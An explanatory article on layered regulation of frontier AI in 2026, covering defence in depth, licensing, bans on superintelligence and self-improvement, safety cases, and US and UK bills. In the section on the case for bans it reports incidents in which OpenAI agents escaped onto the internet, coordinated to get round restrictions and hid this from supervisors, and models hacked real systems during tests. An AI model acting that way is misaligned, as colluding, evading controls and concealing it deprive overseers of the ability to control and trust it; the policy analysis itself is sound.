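# Layered regulation of frontier AI: licences, bans on self-improvement and mandatory safety cases

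## What layered regulation of frontier AI is

Layered regulation of frontier AI puts several separate legal barriers between the development of a very capable AI model and the harm the model might do. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the systems that companies build on them. A layered regime might ban some systems and activities, require a licence for the rest, make developers prove that their models are safe, monitor those models, and let the government shut one down in an emergency. Members of the United States Congress proposed various combinations of these measures during 2026, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

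### Defence in depth

The underlying idea comes from nuclear engineering, where it is called defence in depth. Early reactor designers placed several physical barriers between the radioactive fuel and the outside world. A water-cooled reactor typically has four: the solid material of the fuel, the cladding around it, the boundary of the cooling circuit, and the containment system. Nothing protected the barriers themselves, so engineers added successive levels of equipment and procedures to keep them intact, at first three and later five. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out the five levels. The table gives the purpose of each level and its nearest counterpart in AI law.

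| Level | Purpose in a nuclear plant | Nearest counterpart in AI law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Prohibitions; licences that depend on proof of safety |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Tests during training; monitoring by outside evaluators |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Shutdown mechanisms and safeguards that a licence requires |
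| 4 | Control severe conditions and stop them from getting worse | Government orders to slow or shut down a model |
| 5 | Limit the harm outside the plant | Emergency response, and defences elsewhere in society |

Each level takes effect when the one before it fails. Prevention has priority because a plant behaves less predictably once it has left normal operation, which makes later measures less reliable. The levels also have to be independent. A fire or an earthquake can start an accident and also disable the equipment meant to deal with it. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several barriers a common-cause failure. The IAEA's advisers also held that a plant that lacks one level may not keep running just because it has the others. They reconsidered the concept for a new generation of small reactors in the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety*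 (2024), and held that it was still valid but that experience called for stronger independence between levels.

The AI column of the table is a loose analogy. A ban and a licence both work at the level of prevention, so combining them in a statute does not create two levels of defence. Unlike a steel containment vessel, which physically holds gas in, a legal barrier works only if people comply with it or someone makes them.

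In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step, with evidence, why its system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that British regulators formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965. According to the paper, a proper safety case starts with the design of a system and grows until the system goes out of service. In a layered AI regime, it would supply the evidence a regulator uses to decide whether the other layers are sound.

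### Notification, registration, licence and ban

Laws that sound alike can place very different duties on a developer, depending on who has to act first and who has to prove something.

| Instrument | Who acts first | Who must prove what | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer tells the government of its plans | The government must find grounds to intervene | The work goes ahead |
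| Registration | The developer enters itself or its model on a register and reports regularly | The government must find grounds to intervene | The work goes ahead once the entry is complete |
| Licence | The developer applies, with evidence, and waits | The developer must show that it meets the safety standard | The work does not start |
| Ban | Nobody applies; the government pursues violators | The government must show that the system falls under the ban | The work remains illegal |

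The last column matters most in practice. An overworked regulator lets everything through under notification or registration but delays everything under a licence, which is what supporters of licensing want and opponents fear. Under a ban, a developer could show that its system was harmless and still be breaking the law. A moratorium is a ban with an end date or an end condition. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is an example, since it would forbid self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

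These categories overlap in real proposals. A licence with automatic approval works much like registration. A power to block a model after notification looks like a licence, but it leaves the burden of proof with the government. A licence can cover a company, as a banking licence does, or a single act, such as one training run.

### One model through all the layers

Suppose a company plans a new model, called Heron, that will take 10^27 computing operations to train. The steps below combine several proposals, and no single bill contains them all.

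The company would first have to check its plan against the prohibitions. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a campaign group, would forbid AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that improves or develops other AI. If Heron fell under neither prohibition, the company would need a training licence, which the brief would require for any model above 10^25 operations. To get the licence, the company would have to present a plan for reducing risks, with procedures for shutting the model down. The data centre would need its own licence and would have to verify its customers' identities.

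*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes reaching the same point more gradually. At first, a company would only have to give notice of a planned training run. Later it would have to submit a safety case before training, covering the capabilities it expects, its protection against theft and its plans for testing. Eventually the run would need regulatory approval in advance, as rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already do. While Heron trains, auditors would receive anonymised reports of how the data centre uses its chips, so that nobody could hide a second, undeclared run alongside it.

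When training ends, the company's own engineers start to use Heron, perhaps to write code for its successor. This is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Older product-safety law barely covers it, because no customer has bought anything yet. For Heron it may be the riskiest stage, since the model may have access to the company's code and computers. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed that companies assess the risks before they train or internally deploy an advanced model. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, his outline also included independent evaluators with access close to an employee's, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop the next one.

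Public release needs a new decision, because a safety case that covered a few hundred supervised employees does not cover millions of strangers, some of whom will try to misuse the model. In Belfield's scheme, independent testers examine Heron, and the regulator can then authorise release, demand more tests, or require the company to add safeguards or retrain the model.

The duty to monitor for problems continues after release. Under ControlAI's plan, a firm that builds a product on Heron needs an application licence, which it receives automatically unless the product makes the model significantly more capable. If something goes wrong, emergency powers apply. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would create such powers. Companies would have to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and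 the department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

That bill also shows how a layer can miss relevant cases. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill as introduced would apparently not have covered it. It would apparently not cover Heron either until the day of Heron's release.

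### Recursive self-improvement

Several of these layers respond to the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The term is narrower than automated AI research, which covers any AI work on AI, with or without human direction. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, distinguishes a system that makes one bounded improvement from one that improves the process of making further improvements. In "full" recursive self-improvement, humans contribute almost nothing. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, suggests that progress might then run at 2, 5, 10 or even 20 times its present speed. Those multiples are conjecture, and their wide range reflects how little anyone knows about the process.

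Besides speed, the worry is that if people do less of the work, they will also understand less of the result, and a hidden fault in one model could pass into its successors before anyone finds it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." By comparison, most severe nuclear accidents develop slowly enough for staff to diagnose the plant and restore what has failed, as the IAEA's advisers noted in 1996, and part of their fourth level depends on having that time. Rapid self-improvement would leave less time to find and fix faults in AI, and a waiting period is meant to restore some of it.

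### From the 2023 proposals to the bills of 2026

Licensing entered the policy debate in earnest in July 2023 with *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). Its 24 listed authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though, according to a note, not every author endorsed every claim. They gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are difficult to make reliable, and released models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement, with licences as the strictest option. Unlike a fine, they noted, a licence takes effect before any harm is done. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, so they reserved it for a time when the danger was greater. They also noted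 that requiring a licence only for release might come too late, since companies use models internally first and thieves can steal them before release.

During the same period, there were calls for a halt. The *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a U.S. Senate bill text from March 2026, cites an appeal to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2023. It also cites a later call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains. California, New York and Illinois passed milder laws. These centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois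 will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*.

The stronger ideas reached Congress in the autumn of 2026. On 3 September Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Three weeks later he and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI development, and then require federal approval before deployment. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three further bills that were in circulation by early December. All three would create a regulator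 in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment, and would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

### Three positions

Supporters of bans backed by licences want the law to prohibit some kinds of AI whatever evidence a developer offers. All of them would ban superintelligence. ControlAI would also ban AI that improves AI, and Casar says his bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", in the words of the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Developers of other frontier systems would need a licence.

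Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable, and represents a position that relies on approval and limits on the pace of self-improvement. Under this approach, the law would require a developer to show that a model meets safety thresholds before the next step, and a regulator could stop a model that fails. The law would also slow self-improvement without outlawing it, through waiting periods, required human oversight, or a cap, as California's governor has recommended, on the computing power that companies may devote to AI-run AI research.

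Supporters of disclosure and audits would let developers proceed without permission. The law would require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and admit outside auditors, and the government would have to justify stopping any model. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which predates Amodei's outline by several weeks, is close to this position. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

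## The case for bans backed by licences

A licence depends on evidence of safety, and supporters of bans believe that nobody can supply it for some kinds of AI. No accepted method exists for showing that a system far more capable than its makers will stay under their control. A regulator who received an application for such a system would have to refuse it until the science improved or approve it on inadequate evidence. Supporters would rather have the legislature ban systems that nobody can show to be safe, and allow licences for less capable ones that developers can meaningfully test.

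Refusing in advance is also more practical. A company that applies to release a finished model has already paid for it and will fight hard against a refusal, and an understaffed regulator may give in. If the product is illegal from the start, investors have little reason to fund it.

The argument rests mainly on the size of the possible harm. Regulators of cars and medicines learn from accidents and tighten their rules afterwards. ControlAI points to warnings from Nobel laureates, leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies that advanced AI could drive humanity extinct, which would make it impossible to correct the rules afterwards. When Bernie Sanders presented his bill, he feared a smaller catastrophe, on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

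The American sponsors rely on events from the summer of 2026 as evidence. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had got onto the internet on their own in July, sent one another tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios reported that the agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions and tried to hide it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that OpenAI later admitted access to four public services besides Hugging Face, that Anthropic's models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests, and that a Meta model hacked another company.

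These incidents are good evidence that developers could not contain the models they already had, but weaker evidence that nobody could show a more powerful system to be safe, which is the claim the case for a ban depends on. Meta's model reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a test, and a competent licensing inspector might catch such a mistake.

The sponsors also argue that voluntary restraint has failed. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if their systems outgrew their safeguards, and Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. Sanders's office claimed that none of them had taken "meaningful steps" to keep these promises. Even if that claim is wrong, a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, and a law would bind all of them at once.

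Boston 25 News reported that several current employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thinks that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity." This is only his opinion, but it runs against his financial interest.

### ControlAI's plan and its later brief

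ControlAI gave the fullest version of this position in *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan from 2024. In the first phase, countries pass laws and set up institutions that should keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international institutions keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. In the third, scientists learn how to measure intelligence and how to engineer AI that is safe by design. The prohibition is meant to give scientists time for this research, which fits the premise that the obstacle is the present state of the science.

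The first phase depends on four conditions, and ControlAI turned all of them into prohibitions in its later brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*.

- No AI may improve or develop other AI. The aim is to keep people in the process, because a regulator cannot inspect models that replace one another faster than it can test them. The rule applies particularly to systems "not directly written by humans". That wording spares a programmer's script but catches every chatbot, since developers do not write a language model line by line. They run an automatic search that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers improve.
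- No AI may be able to escape its environment. ControlAI would also let the regulator forbid access to outside networks that the developer has authorised, if the regulator considers the degree of access unsafe by design. That could cover an agent that a company deliberately sends onto the web to do its customers' shopping.
- No AI may be "unbounded", by which ControlAI means that it lacks a safety case.
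- No AI may surpass human intelligence in general tasks. This works as a backstop. Even a system that people designed by hand, kept isolated and understood well would be illegal above this level.

The rule against unbounded AI is listed as a prohibition but works like a licence condition, because a system becomes legal once its developer produces a safety case. ControlAI would apply the prohibitions even to models below the licensing thresholds, and the brief contains no exemption for small models. Read literally, the rule would require a safety case even for a student's home-made model.

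The three licences below the prohibitions cover training, data centres and applications, and each is supposed to cover a gap in another. Suppose the company behind Heron skips the training licence and quietly rents chips. The data centre has to track its hardware and identify its customers, so it should detect the run. ControlAI would require a data-centre licence above 10^17 operations per second. This threshold is low enough that a site just below it would need more than three years of uninterrupted work to reach 10^25 operations, where the training licence begins to apply. To complete Heron's 10^27 operations in one year, the company would have to spread the work over more than 300 such sites.

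Now suppose the company gets its licence, and a customer then adapts Heron and makes it much more capable. The training licence covered only the original model, so the customer would have to apply for an application licence, which would not be granted automatically.

A harder case is a small laboratory that discovers a very efficient training method and builds a dangerous model with far less than 10^25 operations. The licensing rules for large models would not cover it, but the prohibitions would still apply, so the regulator could delete the system and pursue criminal charges against the developer. The AI Safety Board, which sets the thresholds on the advice of a scientific group, could lower them for everybody else. But it is unclear how the regulator would find the laboratory, because the monitoring in the brief tracks large concentrations of computing power.

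ControlAI would give these powers to the national AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had begun to set up to test models. Existing institutes already employ people who know how to do this, whereas a new regulator would need some years to recruit them. But the institutes would need very different legal authority, because seizing or deleting a model requires powers that testing it with the developer's consent does not.

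### The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

ControlAI then drafted a statute with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI published the bill on 7 September 2026, a day before Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, was due to present it in Parliament.

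ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, circumvent, subvert or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition is based on this danger rather than on a comparison with human intelligence, so a brilliant but harmless system would fall outside it. A court would also have to judge what a system could do to an army, which nobody can safely test.

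ControlAI deals with that difficulty by regulating what comes before superintelligence, which the draft calls precursors.

| Precursor | What it covers | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power built for AI; the Home Secretary may add others | Make designated suppliers record their customers and report their capacity |
| Skills | Carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, each with little human direction | Make developers take prescribed precautions against material improvement |
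| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Make the activity itself a crime |

The Home Secretary would be the regulator and could delegate enforcement to another public authority. The draft would allow this to be the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, as the LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) had proposed.

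It would be a crime to develop superintelligence, or to help anyone else develop it, whether intentionally or recklessly. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would have to order the forfeiture of the model, training data, code and hardware, and normally their destruction. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research.

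Several clauses make recklessness easier to prove. If a developer's work has materially improved a precursor skill, the court presumes a substantial risk. If the developer also ignored a prescribed precaution connected with that risk, that establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. A developer accused of acting intentionally cannot plead that the work was meant to do good or that the company was following a voluntary code. When a court weighs recklessness, it must also disregard extra precautions designed to manage the risks of superintelligence rather than prevent it, so a safety case does not help the developer once a project falls under the ban.

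The draft contains no licences. A developer who stays clear of the prohibitions needs no permission but must take the prescribed precautions, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. This moves much of the burden of proof to the government. Before making these rules, the Home Secretary must lay before Parliament a "precautionary assessment", which is close to a safety case for the regulations. It must describe the threats, explain how each precaution reduces them, and give reasons for believing that the precautions are adequate together and no stricter than necessary. The Home Secretary must review it at least every six months.

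The later barriers are better developed. Inspectors could enter a company's premises and operate any AI system there, and could order the company not to watch or record the test, which would make it harder to train a model to pass. If a precursor skill came near a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could order the developer to stop even if nobody had broken the law. The order would last up to six months, and renewing it would require a statement to Parliament. This power covers the case where every developer obeys the rules but the rules are wrong. The government would also have to plan how to keep essential services running if someone did build a superintelligence, and rehearse those plans twice a year. This corresponds to the fifth level of nuclear defence in depth.

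Heavy penalties give people a reason to hide accidents. The draft would therefore have the Home Secretary set up a scheme within six months for companies that report accidental breaches, provided they had taken the prescribed measures beforehand, and another to protect whistleblowers.

The broadest clause is probably the one on helping to develop superintelligence. Work designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill counts as help, and "material" means that an expert would see a meaningful increase. On a literal reading, engineers at a British security firm would risk a life sentence for training a model to break into clients' networks, at the clients' request, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Their good intentions would be no defence. The draft also has smaller faults, such as a penalty for ignoring precautions that refers to the wrong subsection, one about the Home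 Secretary's own duty to carry out reviews.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, on 23 September 2026. Its combination of a ban, a pause and approvals is closer to the structure of ControlAI's brief than the British draft is.

The permanent ban covers developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A further ban applies to systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists among these the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

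The pause would stop the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. Casar told reporters that it would not cover all AI systems, and he praised medical breakthroughs. The sponsors' two summaries contain no definition of "advanced" and no end date for the pause. A president could therefore prolong the pause by failing to set up a regulator they disliked, or rush out weak rules to end it.

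That regulator would be a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a seat in the cabinet and a board of expert advisers. Companies would submit plans to it before starting development and need its final approval before public deployment. It would monitor models throughout their life cycle, and Tom's Guide reports that it could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

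People who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, a figure the sponsors chose to resemble the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit its intellectual property, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of its charter. For a large company, dissolution is a much harsher threat than the British fine. That harshness might also make a prosecutor hesitate to use it, since dissolution would hurt customers and employees as well as managers.

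Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would be narrower, imposing a moratorium only on self-improving AI. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has also called for an agreement with Beijing on basic inspections and safety standards. A moratorium makes sense if one expects adequate safeguards to arrive, while a permanent ban like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill implies either that they never will or that superintelligence would be unwelcome even with them.

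### Whether the ban covers AI already in use

Superintelligence has no settled legal definition, and the sponsors of these bills have changed theirs. Sobel had earlier proposed an amendment with its own definition, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes. Sanders and Casar defined the term more broadly in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary of the American bill they published on 3 September, than in their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted.

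| Text | What makes a system superintelligent | What a prosecutor would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's brief | It surpasses human intelligence in general tasks | Superiority over humans, on tasks that the regulator chooses |
| ControlAI on Sobel's amendment | It can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability | All three abilities |
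| ControlAI's draft bill | It can seriously damage UK security by defeating the authorities | A capacity for serious damage |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | It matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so; or it can disempower humanity | Equality with humans on many tasks would be enough |
| Orlando Advocate, 23 September | It exceeds humans across most domains; or it can destroy or disempower humanity | Superiority in most domains, or the capacity for catastrophe |

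Under the earlier of the two American versions, a chatbot that merely equalled people at a broad range of tasks would arguably have been illegal. The later version requires a system to exceed people in most domains. It does not specify which people, and a model can easily beat the average adult in a domain but lose to the best expert. In Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, a transcript of his public remarks, Casar describes the target more narrowly, as AI that goes beyond human capabilities "to control it or turn it off". But that description is not part of the definition in the release, and a court would apply the wording of the statute.

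The most serious criticism concerns the bill's precursors, defined as any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six, including inside a company. An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November 2026 that this would criminalise AI that people already use. The first precursor listed is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Yet the sponsors warned in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed precursor. By the sponsors' account, then, leading AI companies already possess systems that the bill would forbid.

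Reason also cites an early November estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. On well-specified tasks, METR found, Anthropic's models were getting better roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. According to the article, lawyers would not need to argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, because the bill uses "automate" without any such qualification.

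Supporters can reply that the article conflates two rules. Nobody claims that current models are superintelligent, and the definition of superintelligence does not depend on the precursors. That is correct, but it does little to help a company that faces prosecution over a precursor.

A better reply is that the sponsors meant the bill to cover existing systems. Casar promised in the Orlando Advocate that it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, and the new department would supervise their removal. On this reading, a company could remove the forbidden capability and keep selling the rest of the product. Punishing possession before any harm has happened is not unusual, since governments already prosecute people for hoarding bomb-making material.

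The comparison has limits, though. An inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but there is no natural unit for measuring a capacity that "could lead to" something else. It may also be impossible to remove such a capacity without damaging the product. A model that writes software well can also write the software that AI researchers use, and a company can hardly remove one ability and keep the other.

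On the wording that Reason quotes, the article is right that the precursor clause catches AI already in use. But this is a drafting fault, and ControlAI's British draft suggests a way to fix it. Its precursor offences cover improving a precursor skill or pursuing automated research. Possessing or running an existing model with such a skill would not be an offence unless the model was itself a superintelligence. If Congress copied this structure, current products could stay on the market, but developers would have to stop making their successors more dangerous. A company that already uses its models to automate research would still have to stop doing so, which is what the sponsors want. Congress would also have to define automated research precisely enough for a court to recognise it.

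Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Supporters have a fairly strong answer. A law that punished only people who set out to build superintelligence would miss the more likely offender, who sets out to build a better product and ignores the warnings. But punishing recklessness is fair only if people can tell roughly what is banned, so this answer also depends on a clearer definition of the precursors.

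### Prospects in London and Washington

The British bill has almost no chance of becoming law. It is a private member's bill, proposed by an individual MP without government support. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely pass because Parliament has so little time for them. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not back the bill, though ministers remained open to narrower measures against national security risks. The bill's definition, which emphasises the army and the police, may suit discussion of those measures better than a definition based on intelligence would.

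Its supporters also want international regulation. Sobel wants ministers to treat superintelligence as a national security threat and to put AI regulation on the agenda of the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. More than 125 parliamentarians have joined a coalition supporting ControlAI's call for binding rules. ControlAI presents a domestic ban as a step towards an international one, which the draft would require the Home Secretary to pursue by treaty.

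The Sanders–Casar bill remained in committee, and President Trump opposes the idea behind it. He told the United Nations in September, the day before the bill was introduced, that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Some natural allies also hesitated. According to Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

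Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs, and they may well propose less. Soon after the November elections Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November he suggested a "skinny bill" that would restrain self-improvement until people had better control of it, and he thought it might attract some Republicans. That hope has a little support from outside Congress, where Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, agree in opposing data centres.

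A short bill of that kind would resemble Khanna's plan more than the act Casar introduced in September. It might pass more easily, but without a department to issue licences it would depend almost entirely on the self-improvement clause. Reason found that part of the original bill the hardest to reconcile with the AI that companies already use.

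## The case for approval and speed limits instead of bans

Amodei bases his alternative to a ban on the fact that AI companies were using AI to improve AI for years before anyone proposed to outlaw it. Olle Häggström quotes the passage in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, Anthropic's models make the arithmetic on its chips more efficient and write code for filtering data. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks AI may be capable of in the near future and considers dangerous for any company to attempt. He wants the law to slow progress towards full recursive self-improvement while leaving the ordinary uses alone.

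The argument also assumes that the danger depends on how developers behave. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can inspect its workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a careful developer can make the risk very small, and the law needs a way to stop careless developers without also stopping careful ones, as a ban would.

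The reason for a speed limit is that careful work takes time. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense to him because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about alignment, the work of making a system behave as people intend. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

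This is also an argument against ControlAI's plan for a 20-year halt. If researchers learn most from models that are close to the dangerous ones, a long ban would leave them studying systems that become less and less relevant. A supporter of the ban could reply that researchers are far from understanding the models they already have.

Amodei adds that a pause would delay cures for major diseases and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. An approval regime is also easier to adjust than a ban, which a legislature would have to amend. An agency can lengthen a waiting period when a test goes badly and shorten it when the science improves.

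The weak point is the premise that companies can build very powerful AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would notice if it were false. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But nobody can enforce a promise that depends on what a company believes, so the case for his approach requires someone outside the company to decide when to stop.

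### How approval regulation works

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for frontier AI, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval. The regulator bases its decision on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. The proposal takes most of its design from type certification, the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an aircraft. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets the standards, and the regulator can withhold the certificate if it is not convinced.

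This fits the release of a finished model fairly well but training badly, because nobody can experiment on a model that does not exist yet. Approval before training has to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. In that respect it is closer to permission for a rocket launch, one of Belfield's comparisons.

His phased approach would tighten the rules as the risks rise, moving from notification to risk assessment before training and finally to preapproval. A regulator could also compare several rounds of forecasts with the resulting models before it had to base a decision on a forecast. In the middle phase, independent assessors could give the company feedback on its plan.

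Belfield expects the extra burden to be small, because only a few companies do frontier training runs, each does one or two a year, and they already plan them at length. To enforce the scheme, he suggests that governments let only participating companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. The scheme assumes that progress will continue to require enormous amounts of computing power, and he concedes that it would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms reduced that need.

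Approval in advance also has support outside the industry. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from October 2026, argues that liability and insurance work only for harms that money can repair. A fund can compensate the victims of a chemical plant explosion, but nobody could compensate the victims of an existential catastrophe, so the article calls for licensing and independent testing before deployment. Amodei wants liability as well as prior approval. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that compliance with AI legislation should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through lack of reasonable care.

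### From transparency to five principles

In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic supported transparency rules, because it could not yet tell what form the dangers would take and feared that early legislation would target the wrong ones. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that he had come to support approval because Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, had shown that frontier AI posed real risks to cybersecurity, and he expected biological risks to follow.

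The June proposal was modelled on the FAA. Qualified outsiders, either an agency or private organisations authorised by the government, would test every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those risks and with protections against political favouritism. Amodei left stricter measures for a time when AI looked less like aircraft and more like weaponisable nuclear material.

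The pressure to slow down grew quickly over the summer. In June Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, as Isidore (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*. Employees of AI companies then circulated a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for preparations that would make a slowdown possible. People argued afterwards about when a slowdown would be prudent, according to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. A blogger who missed the chance to sign supported the letter in *We Should Slow Down* (2026) because he feared that rapid change would strain a fragile society and that competition and debt were driving the companies on. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how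 AI is accelerating its own work*.

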